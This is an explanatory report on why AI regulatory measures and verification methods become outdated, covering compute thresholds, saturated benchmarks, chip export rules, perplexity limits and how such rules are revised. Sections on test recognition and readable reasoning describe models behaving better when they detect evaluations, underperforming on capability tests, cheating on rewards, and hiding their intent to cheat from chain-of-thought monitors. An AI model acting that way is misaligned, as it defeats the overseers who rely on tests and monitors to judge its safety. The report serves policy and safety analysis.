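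Buying paperless voting machines was closer than adopting QWERTY to the avoidable error that Liebowitz and Margolis look for. Optical scanners, which count hand-marked paper ballots, were already in wide use in 2002. In July 2003 computer scientists at Johns Hopkins and Rice universities reported serious security flaws in software from Diebold, which supplied Georgia and Maryland. Officials who bought paperless machines after that had been warned of the risk and could have chosen scanners instead.

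Touchscreens did have advantages. Blind voters could listen to the choices and vote without help, and the machines stopped people from accidentally choosing two candidates for one office. Federal money wasn't the only reason for adopting them either. Georgia used its touchscreens statewide a week after the Act was signed, so it must have chosen them earlier.

Florida's experience suggests that a state with a strong reason and the money could replace its machines within about a year. In Maryland, the old method stayed in use for nine years after legislators had agreed on a better one. Such delays are more likely when a law funds the first generation of equipment but not the second.

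### How long AI hardware would fix a choice in place

A compulsory feature in AI chips would resemble the voting machines more than Utah's certificates. Companies would have to install it in a very large number of chips, which their customers would own. How long the feature stayed in use would depend partly on how long the chips did.

Company accounts give a rough idea of how long servers stay in use. In 2025 Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of their servers over six years, while Amazon had shortened the period for some of its equipment from six years to five. These are accounting estimates, and an owner may retire a chip sooner if newer ones do the same work with much less electricity, or keep it longer for less demanding jobs.

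Suppose a law requires a hardware feature in all chips sold from 2028, and manufacturers switch to a better feature at the start of 2031. Suppose also that every chip stays in service for six years. If manufacturers sell the same number of chips every year, half of those in service at the end of 2033 will still have the old feature. If sales double every year, the share will be about 11%.

Rapid growth therefore makes lock-in less serious for a regulator that cares about total computing power. But it doesn't reduce the number of old chips, and a smuggler could seek out those with the weaker feature.

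Many parts of a verification method can change without new chips:

| Method | What the overseer or company can update | What is harder to change |
|---|---|---|
| Ping-based location checks | Server locations, time limits and much of the chip's control software | The way the chip protects its secret key |
| Power sensors and network taps | Analysis software, and the devices themselves if they sit outside the chip | The points in a data centre where devices can be attached |
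| Dangerous-capability tests | The whole test | Comparisons with scores from earlier tests |
| Watermarks on AI-generated content | The mark on new content | Marks on content already published, which only the old detector may recognise |

Even a software update usually needs the owner's cooperation, which a smuggler would refuse. The regulator could stop accepting answers from the old software, but this would show only which chips had not been updated, not where they were.

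Some code can't be updated. When a chip starts, it typically runs a small program, permanently stored by the manufacturer, that checks whether the rest of the software is genuine. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the permanent start-up code of the Nvidia chip inside Nintendo's Switch console. Owners could use the flaw to run unauthorised software. No update could remove it from the millions of consoles already sold, so Nintendo could fix only new ones, by using revised chips.

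A law that required a special circuit for signing location reports could create the same problem. The circuit might permanently set the signature method, the key length and where the chip stores the key. If someone later learned to forge the signatures, the regulator would be requiring a feature that it could not repair. The Chip Security Act's clause on hardware changes lowers this risk, but it also weakens protection against people who physically hold a chip.

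Designers could avoid some of the lock-in by building a small protected processor that runs replaceable code, instead of a circuit that can perform only one check. The regulator could then change the check without replacing the processor. However, the device would be more complicated, with more code for an attacker to exploit, and someone would have to control the key that authorises updates. If the chip's manufacturer controlled it, the regulator would need the company's cooperation for every improvement to the check.

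## How an adopted method stops working

A verification method can run perfectly and still stop measuring what the rule depends on. A software update can't fix that, though it can repair a flaw in a location check. Some methods fail suddenly. The designers of HAWK, a digital-signature scheme, withdrew it in July 2026, a day after an attack on it was published. Others become less reliable gradually. A measure can stop tracking what it stood for, companies can design their products around it, or the system under test can behave differently because it is being tested.

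### Compute thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" have extra duties, such as evaluating their models and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). It uses computation as a stand-in for capability because developers can work out the number of operations fairly easily, even before training ends, and nobody can do the same for capability.

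Training computation becomes a less reliable guide to a model's capability as training methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years and about 1.2 × 10²³ after four. A developer could then train an equally capable model and stay far below the threshold. Tripling is a reasonable guess for the years before the Act. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold improvement a year. The estimate ranged from five to 14 months, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 1.8 to 5.3 times a year.

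The research group Epoch AI calls this kind of improvement "software efficiency" and uses statistics to separate it from the gains from using more computation. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek's published figures imply that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the leading models of the time.

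By late 2026, some frontier models fell below the compute threshold in laws meant to cover them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most advanced models, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. On 4 December, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than this to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that he also said reliance on the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without a single training run above 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

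Anthropic has proposed lowering the American threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would burden smaller companies and help their richer rivals. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times the proposed cutoff. That figure is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's disclosure, unless other companies use at least ten times as much computation as Anthropic for similar results. They may, since McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers and that the lower threshold would therefore affect it more than most.

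Sacks has a point about cost, though. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million. Many companies far from the frontier can afford that. As a fixed threshold ages, it therefore misses efficient models that are dangerous and catches ordinary ones whose developers spent more. Limiting the duty to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, helps only with the second error.

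The EU's threshold is more flexible than a plain cutoff, because a model that exceeds it is only presumed to pose systemic risk. The provider can argue that it doesn't, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the number. But providers only have to notify the Commission about models above the threshold, so officials have to find dangerous models below it themselves.

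Thresholds of this kind also leave out the computation that users spend running a model. The AI Act's preamble counts work done to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, but not this later computation. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of writing a program that breaks into a certain computer, and that anyone can see at once whether the program worked. If the attempts are independent, a user who can pay for 60 of them has a 95% chance of at least one success, with no change to the model or its training.

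### Benchmarks at the top of their scale

A regulator could avoid some of these problems by measuring capability directly with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks. But benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020, was for years a standard way to compare language models. Random guessing scores 25%. The newsletter Understanding AI reports scores of 43.9% for GPT-3, the best model when the exam appeared, 86.4% for GPT-4, and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. AI companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't learned the answer key can't score much above 93%.

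FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, became saturated in 14 months, compared with about five years for MMLU. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated.

How much saturation matters depends on how the law uses the score. A law that required a licence for any model scoring above 50% on Tier 4 would have applied to no model in July 2025, and would still apply correctly to GPT-6 Astra today, because a score above 50% still indicates the same level of capability. But if the law also imposed stricter duties on models twice as capable as that, no score on the test could identify them. Regulators can also still use a saturated test to clear weak models. A small model that fails an old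 hacking exam is probably poor at hacking, provided that it did not underperform deliberately.

Scores can also rise because a model was trained on the test questions. Developers may do this unintentionally if the questions leak onto the internet, and the model then reproduces answers it could not have worked out. Keeping the questions secret prevents this for a while, but each test exposes them to the company whose model takes it, unless the evaluator controls the computer on which the model runs.

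Combining many benchmarks on one scale, as Epoch AI's capabilities index does, helps postpone saturation because harder tests can separate models that all get full marks on the easier ones. But someone still has to keep writing tests that the best models fail, and that is getting harder.

### Designing products around the number

Compute thresholds would become outdated even if nobody paid attention to them. In other cases, the regulated companies change the measured value themselves, which they can do legally. Goodhart's law, an economist's warning quoted in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, says that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

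In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The main restriction covered only chips that reached two thresholds. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it handles. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it was restricted. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processor but a connection slow enough to fall below the second threshold.

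| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | Position under the export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until the 2023 rewrite |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until the 2023 rewrite |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed by the 2023 rewrite; licence required from April 2025 |

The H800 was the more serious case because its score was over three times the limit. Officials had included the connection speed because training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together. But engineers can partly make up for slow connections by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

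The October 2023 rewrite dropped the connection speed and relied on the processing score and that score per unit of chip area. The lowest threshold for a chip as large as Nvidia's H20 was 2,400, and the H20 scored 2,368, about 1% below it. That December, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off, she would control it the next day, but the H20 stayed legal for another 16 months.

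The second rule still worked much better than the first. The H20 has only about 15% of the processing power of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip when officials wrote the rule, so it was a poor substitute for the H100 in training. But its memory was larger and faster, which matters for running finished models because the chip often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating. Running models became a larger part of AI computing as developers began to let them work on a problem for longer before answering. Because the processing score ignored memory, this drift made it a less useful measure, as did Nvidia's design. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 and for chips that matched its memory or connection speed.

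Companies can see from any published limit how powerful a legal product can be, and one that wants to sell in China will build close to it, so it would be unfair to call all this cheating. Officials can set the limit further below the level that worries them, but then sales of some harmless chips are lost. They can also use several measures at once, chosen so that a designer who improves a chip's result on one does worse on another.

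European regulators had the same problem with cars for much longer. Until 2017 a new car model had to pass a laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle, in which the car ran on rollers for about 20 minutes and followed the same gentle pattern of speeds every time. Because the test was predictable, manufacturers could tune an engine to be clean under those conditions. They could also prepare the test car in ways the rules tolerated, such as pumping up the tyres.

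Official test results diverged widely from emissions on the road. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, measured 15 modern diesel cars in real driving. On average they emitted about seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The ICCT also found that the gap between official and real carbon dioxide emissions had grown from about 9% for cars sold in 2001 to about 42% for those sold in 2015. The laboratory equipment was still accurate, but the results reflected how well manufacturers had prepared for the test.

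From September 2017 new models also had to pass a test on public roads, with measuring equipment attached to the exhaust. The weather, traffic and route vary, so an engine has to be clean in a much wider range of conditions. At first regulators allowed a car to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly because portable equipment is less precise. Even with this allowance, the road test was much stricter in practice, since the average car in the ICCT's study would have emitted three times what it allowed.

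Volkswagen went well beyond its competitors' careful tuning. Its engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. But an AI model can come to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators put a model in an invented situation, such as a task with an opportunity to cheat, and watch what it does. These situations often look a little artificial, and models have been trained on a lot of text about AI testing. Needham and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones far better than chance, though less well than people could. In 2026, Apollo Research warned that models adapt their responses to tests. Of four Claude models that Anthropic compared in December 2026,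 the most capable, Fable 5.2, showed the most awareness of being evaluated.

Tests understate misbehaviour when a model recognises them and behaves better as a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. In 10,000 tests, evaluators would see about ten cases of misbehaviour instead of 100, and would report a rate of 0.1%. If the next version recognised 99% of tests, they would see about one case, and might well conclude that the model had become ten times safer, although its behaviour in real use had not changed.

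Evaluators can't simply correct for this, because they don't know the 90% figure. They can count how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test, but a model may notice without mentioning it. Awareness doesn't prove bad intentions either, since a model that recognises a test may behave as it would anyway. But a good result no longer distinguishes a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only when observed.

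The equivalent of the road test is to check a model's behaviour in real use. The evaluator can sample actual tasks, while protecting users' privacy, or build tests from them. But sampling works only once people are using the model, which may be too late for the most serious harms. Companies that use their own models for months before release could collect much of this evidence earlier.

### Readable reasoning

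Overseers have also drawn evidence from the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. A person, or a second model acting as a monitor, can read these steps for signs that the first model is planning to cheat.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model's written reasoning offers a valuable but fragile opportunity to monitor it. On a hard problem, a model can't do all the work internally in a single pass, so it has to use the text as working memory, and a plan that requires many steps will tend to appear there. The opportunity is fragile because it depends on how developers build models. Heavy training for correct answers may cause the text to drift from ordinary language, and developers may train the model to produce reasoning that looks good. Future designs may also do their intermediate work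 in internal numbers and write no text.

A model's written reasoning never fully showed how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the correct answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Korbak and colleagues could reply that using a hint takes little thought, whereas serious misconduct usually takes a lot. That distinction is fair, but it protects overseers only while misconduct remains hard for the model.

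Findings from 2026 suggest that the protection is weakening. 机器之心 summarises three that Kaplan acknowledges. OpenAI found that models can complete more tasks without written reasoning as their basic training improves. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat less readable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when told to. Each finding weakens the argument for expecting monitors to catch misbehaviour, though none shows that they have stopped catching it.

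A legislature that wanted overseers to remain able to read models' reasoning might write: "Developers shall ensure that a model records its reasoning in language that people can read." Without such a law, one company may switch to a design that reasons without text because it is cheaper or more capable. Its competitors would be under pressure to follow, and overseers could lose a useful check within a year or two.

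The clause would also forbid every design that reasons without text, even one that was safer in other ways. If researchers learned to read a model's internal numbers directly, developers still could not rely on that method instead of text reasoning. The law would limit developers to the architecture of 2026, while developers in countries without the law could adopt newer ones.

A developer can also comply with the wording of a mandate for readable reasoning while defeating its purpose. The easiest way to guarantee readable text is to train the model to write it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to leave the intention out and often went on cheating. A mandate could have the same effect across the industry, leading models to write clear prose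 that has little to do with how they reach their answers.

A performance requirement would avoid some of this. The law could require developers to show that a monitor catches a certain share of deliberately planted misbehaviour, and leave open whether it reads text, internal numbers or something else. It could also forbid developers from training a model on the monitor's outputs. Such a rule would fit the purpose better, although a model may recognise that the planted cases are tests. There is still some reason to act early, because developers can change their designs as soon as an unnecessary rule is repealed, whereas those who have abandoned readable reasoning might have to retrain their models to get it back.

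### The proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that would avoid several of these weaknesses. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that the two men did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

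Their yardstick is perplexity. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose it gave the correct token a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another:

1. The loss at each place is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 at the first and 2.08 at the second.
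2. The average loss is 1.39.
3. Perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the average loss, which here gives 4.

On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Either number can be calculated from the other, so people in the debate use "loss" and "perplexity" almost interchangeably. They measure loss after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for things like solving problems and writing working code.

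Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the case for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most of what AI can do draws on this ability to predict, so progress in prediction is the key to progress in general. The measure also has practical advantages. It saturates more slowly than a benchmark, and it reflects improvements in training methods, which a compute threshold misses. A developer can take it before reinforcement learning, when the model has had little training in pursuing goals and is presumably less likely than a finished model to recognise a test and hold back.

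Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

One is that pretraining loss can't register gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's older models bear this out. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, and 机器之心 gives both sets of figures:

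| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

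This objection defeats a limit based on loss alone, but it is weaker against Pachocki's actual proposal, which Kaplan describes as limits based on "loss and other measurements". A limit that applied when a model crossed either of two thresholds, a loss of 0.89 or a score of 145, would have covered both GPT-4.5 and o3.

The relation between loss and capability also seems to change over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Scores on the capabilities index did not speed up nearly as much. So a limit that officials calibrated on the earlier years might have been far too strict or too lenient by the end of 2026. Some of the acceleration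 may not be real, because OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of text from its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concedes this possibility but doubts it.

Kaplan's next objection is Goodhart's law. A developer facing a limit on pretraining loss would want its loss to look worse, and could easily arrange this. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company could change this final phase to get a worse reading, and the model would be little or no worse after reinforcement learning. Customers would not notice, because they don't choose models by their pretraining loss. But to look weaker on a broad capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

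No limit on pretraining loss exists yet, so nobody has been caught evading one, but Nvidia's A800 is a good reason to take the prediction seriously. Nvidia slowed the chip's connection because that hurt its customers less than losing the chip would have. A worse pretraining loss might not hurt them at all. An inspector might uncover the simplest version of the trick by training the model a little further on a standard schedule and checking whether the loss drops sharply. Other versions, such as changing what the model learns to predict, would be harder to undo. Capability tests can also be unreliable, because a model that detects them may underperform even if the company hasn't instructed it to.

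The last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of simulated environments for this stage, and a mistake in one environment's rewards can teach the model to chase scores by improper means. As support, Kaplan cites an automated audit of the four Claude models mentioned earlier, in which a lower score means less misbehaviour. The scores fell steadily from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

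This has the weakest evidence of the three. Four models from one company can't establish a general trend, and Kaplan calls the result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being evaluated, so part of its good score might reflect recognition of the audit. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because it lets a model do more without written reasoning that a monitor could read. Kaplan answers that the monitors will improve along with the models, which may be true but is a forecast. The incentive is easier to believe, because companies that can't improve one stage of training will work harder on the other. According to Lorica, Anthropic also pointed out that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. That would be a problem for any limit that restricts models but not research.

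Mowshowitz raises a practical difficulty that Kaplan's three objections leave out, which is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well and each has a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses are 1.00 and 1.25, so the second looks worse. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this. Agreeing on the text is harder. Every company's models would have to be tested on the same passages, but any company that had the passages in advance could train on them. An independent body could keep them secret and replace them regularly. Until then, as Mowshowitz suggests, the figures are more useful for following one company's models over time than for comparing companies.

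Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both companies have committed to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could take these measurements on unreleased models. They could also serve as the checker that Altman and Brockman's proposal lacks. The evaluators would still need to know which measure to follow when the measures disagree, as happened with GPT-4.5 and o3.

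## How rules and methods are revised

Anthropic wants American legislators to lower the compute threshold for large AI developers from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. In California, that would take a new Act of the legislature. The EU's lawmakers expected their own threshold to age, so they let the European Commission change it without reopening the AI Act. A legislature can choose among several revision procedures, and each tends to stall at a different point:

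| Procedure | What starts it | Who decides | Usual time | How it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New legislation | A bill or proposal | The legislature | Eight months to several years | Lawmakers reopen old disputes or attend to something else |
| Delegated power | An agency's view that a change is needed | The agency, sometimes subject to a veto | Several months | The agency never decides that the time has come |
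| Scheduled review | A date in the law | An agency or the legislature | Every one to five years | The reviewer is late, or nobody acts on the findings |
| Expiry date | A date in the law | The legislature | Set in advance | Lawmakers renew the old text unchanged |
| Approval on application | A company with a new method | An agency | Months per application | The agency has no test for the new kind of method |
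| Reference that follows updates | A new edition of a standard | A standards body, sometimes subject to a veto | Years to write, then automatic | The committee can't agree |

### The EU's power to change its threshold

A delegated power lets an agency amend part of a law within limits set by the legislature. Under *Article 51, EU AI Act*, the Commission "shall" amend the compute threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The Commission has a duty to act, but it also judges when a change is necessary, so a breach would be hard to prove.

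To change the number, the Commission consults experts from the member states and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of comment. It then adopts the change and sends it to Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. An uncontested change would take about four months from the published draft.

That is half the eight months the EU needed to postpone the high-risk duties through full legislation, which usually takes longer. The greater advantage is that Parliament and the Council can reject a delegated change but can't rewrite it, so nobody can use a new threshold as an opportunity to weaken another part of the Act.

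The procedure can still stall at the start. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi added that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. An ageing threshold both catches ordinary models and misses efficient ones, so people who agree that the number is wrong may still disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

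Full legislation can change much more, but lawmakers don't always use it to make large changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act more cosmetic than real. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only gave the EU more time.

### Reviews and expiry dates

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how to update the law's definitions, including those of a "frontier model" and a "large frontier developer". The first report is due by 1 January 2027, four weeks after Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models fell below the threshold.

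The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favour measuring computation rather than capability, so the department may find it easier to recommend a new computation threshold than a different measure.

The department can only recommend changes to the legislature. If it proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in its first report and the legislature agreed during 2027, an ordinary California statute making the change would take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the report, even if nobody opposed it. The Chip Security Act's repeat assessments would avoid this legislative step, because the Commerce Department could act on its own findings.

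An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators, because the rule lapses if they do nothing. In 1988 the US Congress passed a ten-year ban on guns that walk-through metal detectors could not find. It renewed the law in 1998 and 2003. By the next deadline, in December 2013, a designer had published plans for a 3D-printed plastic gun that complied with the law by including a steel block, which the owner could leave out.

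Senator Charles Schumer wanted to require metal parts that owners could not remove. Congress instead renewed the old text for ten years, on the day it was due to expire. The deadline forced a vote, but it also helped opponents of any change, because supporters of a stronger ban did not want to risk letting the existing one lapse.

*Chapter XI* of the AI Act also limits how long the Commission can change the compute threshold, granting the power for five years from 1 August 2024. Under the *EU AI Act*, the Commission must report on the power nine months before it ends, but the power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects. Renewal does not depend on whether the Commission has ever used the power.

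### Approving a method on application

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a reference method for measuring each of several air pollutants, and it lets companies apply for approval of other methods that give equivalent results. For fine particles, the reference method draws air through a filter for 24 hours, and a laboratory then weighs the filter. A company with an automatic monitor can run it beside the reference equipment and submit the results. The EPA has 120 days to respond, but it may respond by asking for more tests.

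A right to apply for approval is of little use to a company until the agency knows how to judge the application. The EPA set its first standard for fine particles in 1997 but did not publish full criteria for approving automatic monitors until 2006. It approved the first one in 2008.

This procedure also favors new methods that reproduce the old one's faults. Some particles evaporate from the filter before the laboratory weighs it. A monitor that counted them would be more accurate, but it might fail the comparison because its results would differ from the reference results. A regulator of AI chips could make the same mistake by approving only location checks that agreed with pings. It could then reject a check that detected stolen keys, because that check would disagree with pings in the cases where pings were wrong.

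### When a private body can change the law

A law that refers to an outside standard can require one fixed edition or whichever edition is current. US federal regulations generally require a fixed edition, so an agency needs a new rule to adopt a later one. A regulation may therefore continue to require an edition that the standards body has replaced.

A reference to a standard "as amended from time to time" avoids this, but it lets a private committee change the law. A vote by its unelected members, some of whom may work for a company's competitors, could make the company's lawful conduct illegal within days. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest, calling this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Courts have since allowed private bodies a role when a public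 agency supervises them.

The objection is stronger when a standard involves more than engineering. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) give the example of a 2021 report from the International Organization for Standardization that lists statistical measures of bias in AI. Which differences in treatment count as discrimination is a legal and political question. Democracies usually leave it to legislators, regulators and courts, which are ultimately accountable to the public.

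In 2008 Congress required toys to meet a safety standard written by ASTM International, a private standards body. When ASTM revises the standard, it must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The revision becomes law 180 days after the notice unless the agency decides within 90 days that the revision does not improve safety. The agency can therefore stop a bad revision, but if it is understaffed, it might let one through by doing nothing.

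### NIST's open competitions

Cryptographers have more experience than most regulators in planning to replace their methods, because they assume that any algorithm may eventually fail. The US standards agency NIST sets cryptographic standards that federal agencies must follow and that companies around the world adopt. It often finds new algorithms through open competitions, in which anyone can submit a design or try to break one.

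NIST is running a competition for digital signatures that could withstand a quantum computer. It asked for designs in 2022, received 50 in June 2023, accepted 40 the following month and later narrowed these to 14. NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) named the nine remaining designs on 14 May 2026, after another 18 months of evaluation. The third round should take about two more years, so the competition will have lasted roughly six years and may still not have produced a standard. Much of that time is useful, because confidence in an algorithm comes from failed attempts to break it.

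NIST also keeps candidates that depend on different mathematical problems. *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) describes this as insurance. Two signature schemes that NIST had already selected rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. If someone found a fast way to solve those problems, NIST would need replacements based on a different kind of problem.

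### How HAWK failed

HAWK was the only lattice-based candidate among the nine, and it relied on a newer assumption than the existing lattice standards did. It disguised a highly structured lattice, and to forge a signature, an attacker would have to recognise that the disguised lattice had the same shape as the original. In its May report, NIST warned that researchers needed to understand this "relatively novel" assumption more fully.

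Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its Claude Mythos Preview model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. The model had occasional guidance from one researcher, who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Breaking the smallest version of HAWK should have taken about 2⁶⁴ steps, but the new attack took about 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remained impractical to break.

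Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July 2026. HAWK's candidacy ended the next day, according to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records that the team withdrew it. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that a secure version of HAWK is still possible but would be too inefficient to compete. Restoring its security would require keys twice as long.

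No one had deployed HAWK, so nobody had to replace it. If NIST had made it a standard in 2024 and manufacturers had built it permanently into chips, replacing it after the same discovery could have taken years. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, also failed late, when researchers broke it in 2022 in about an hour on a laptop.

Still, HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Ducas points out that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached a similar result later the same week. The AI probably found the flaw only slightly sooner than people would have. But if AI makes attacks this cheap, algorithms already in use may also fail with less warning. The security company Keyfactor reports that, days earlier, other research had reduced the estimated security of SQIsign, another of the nine candidates.

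NIST's approach would suit some AI verification methods better than others. A good location protocol should remain secure after its designers publish every detail except the keys, so outsiders could attack it in an open competition. The designers of a dangerous-capability test could publish how they wrote it, but outsiders would have to examine the questions in confidence to keep them out of training data.

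### The slow retirement of SHA-1

Replacing an algorithm already in use is much slower. SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a long file into a short string for a cryptographic commitment. It becomes unsafe for this purpose if someone can find a collision, meaning two different files that produce the same string. A cheating developer could then deposit the string for one training log and later present the other log.

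| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1995 | NIST published SHA-1 |
| 2002 | NIST published SHA-2, a stronger family of hash functions |
| 2005 | Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues announced a way to find a collision in 2⁶⁹ steps instead of 2⁸⁰ |
| 2006 | NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures by the end of 2010 |
| 2011 | NIST allowed agencies to keep creating such signatures until the end of 2013 |
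| 2017 | Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced the first public collision |
| 2022 | NIST announced that agencies must stop using SHA-1 altogether by 31 December 2030 |

If agencies meet the last deadline, SHA-1 will have remained in some official use for 25 years after the first serious attack and 28 years after its replacement became available. This delay was less risky than its length suggests, because many of the remaining uses do not depend on collisions being hard to find. NIST dealt with signatures first because they were most at risk.

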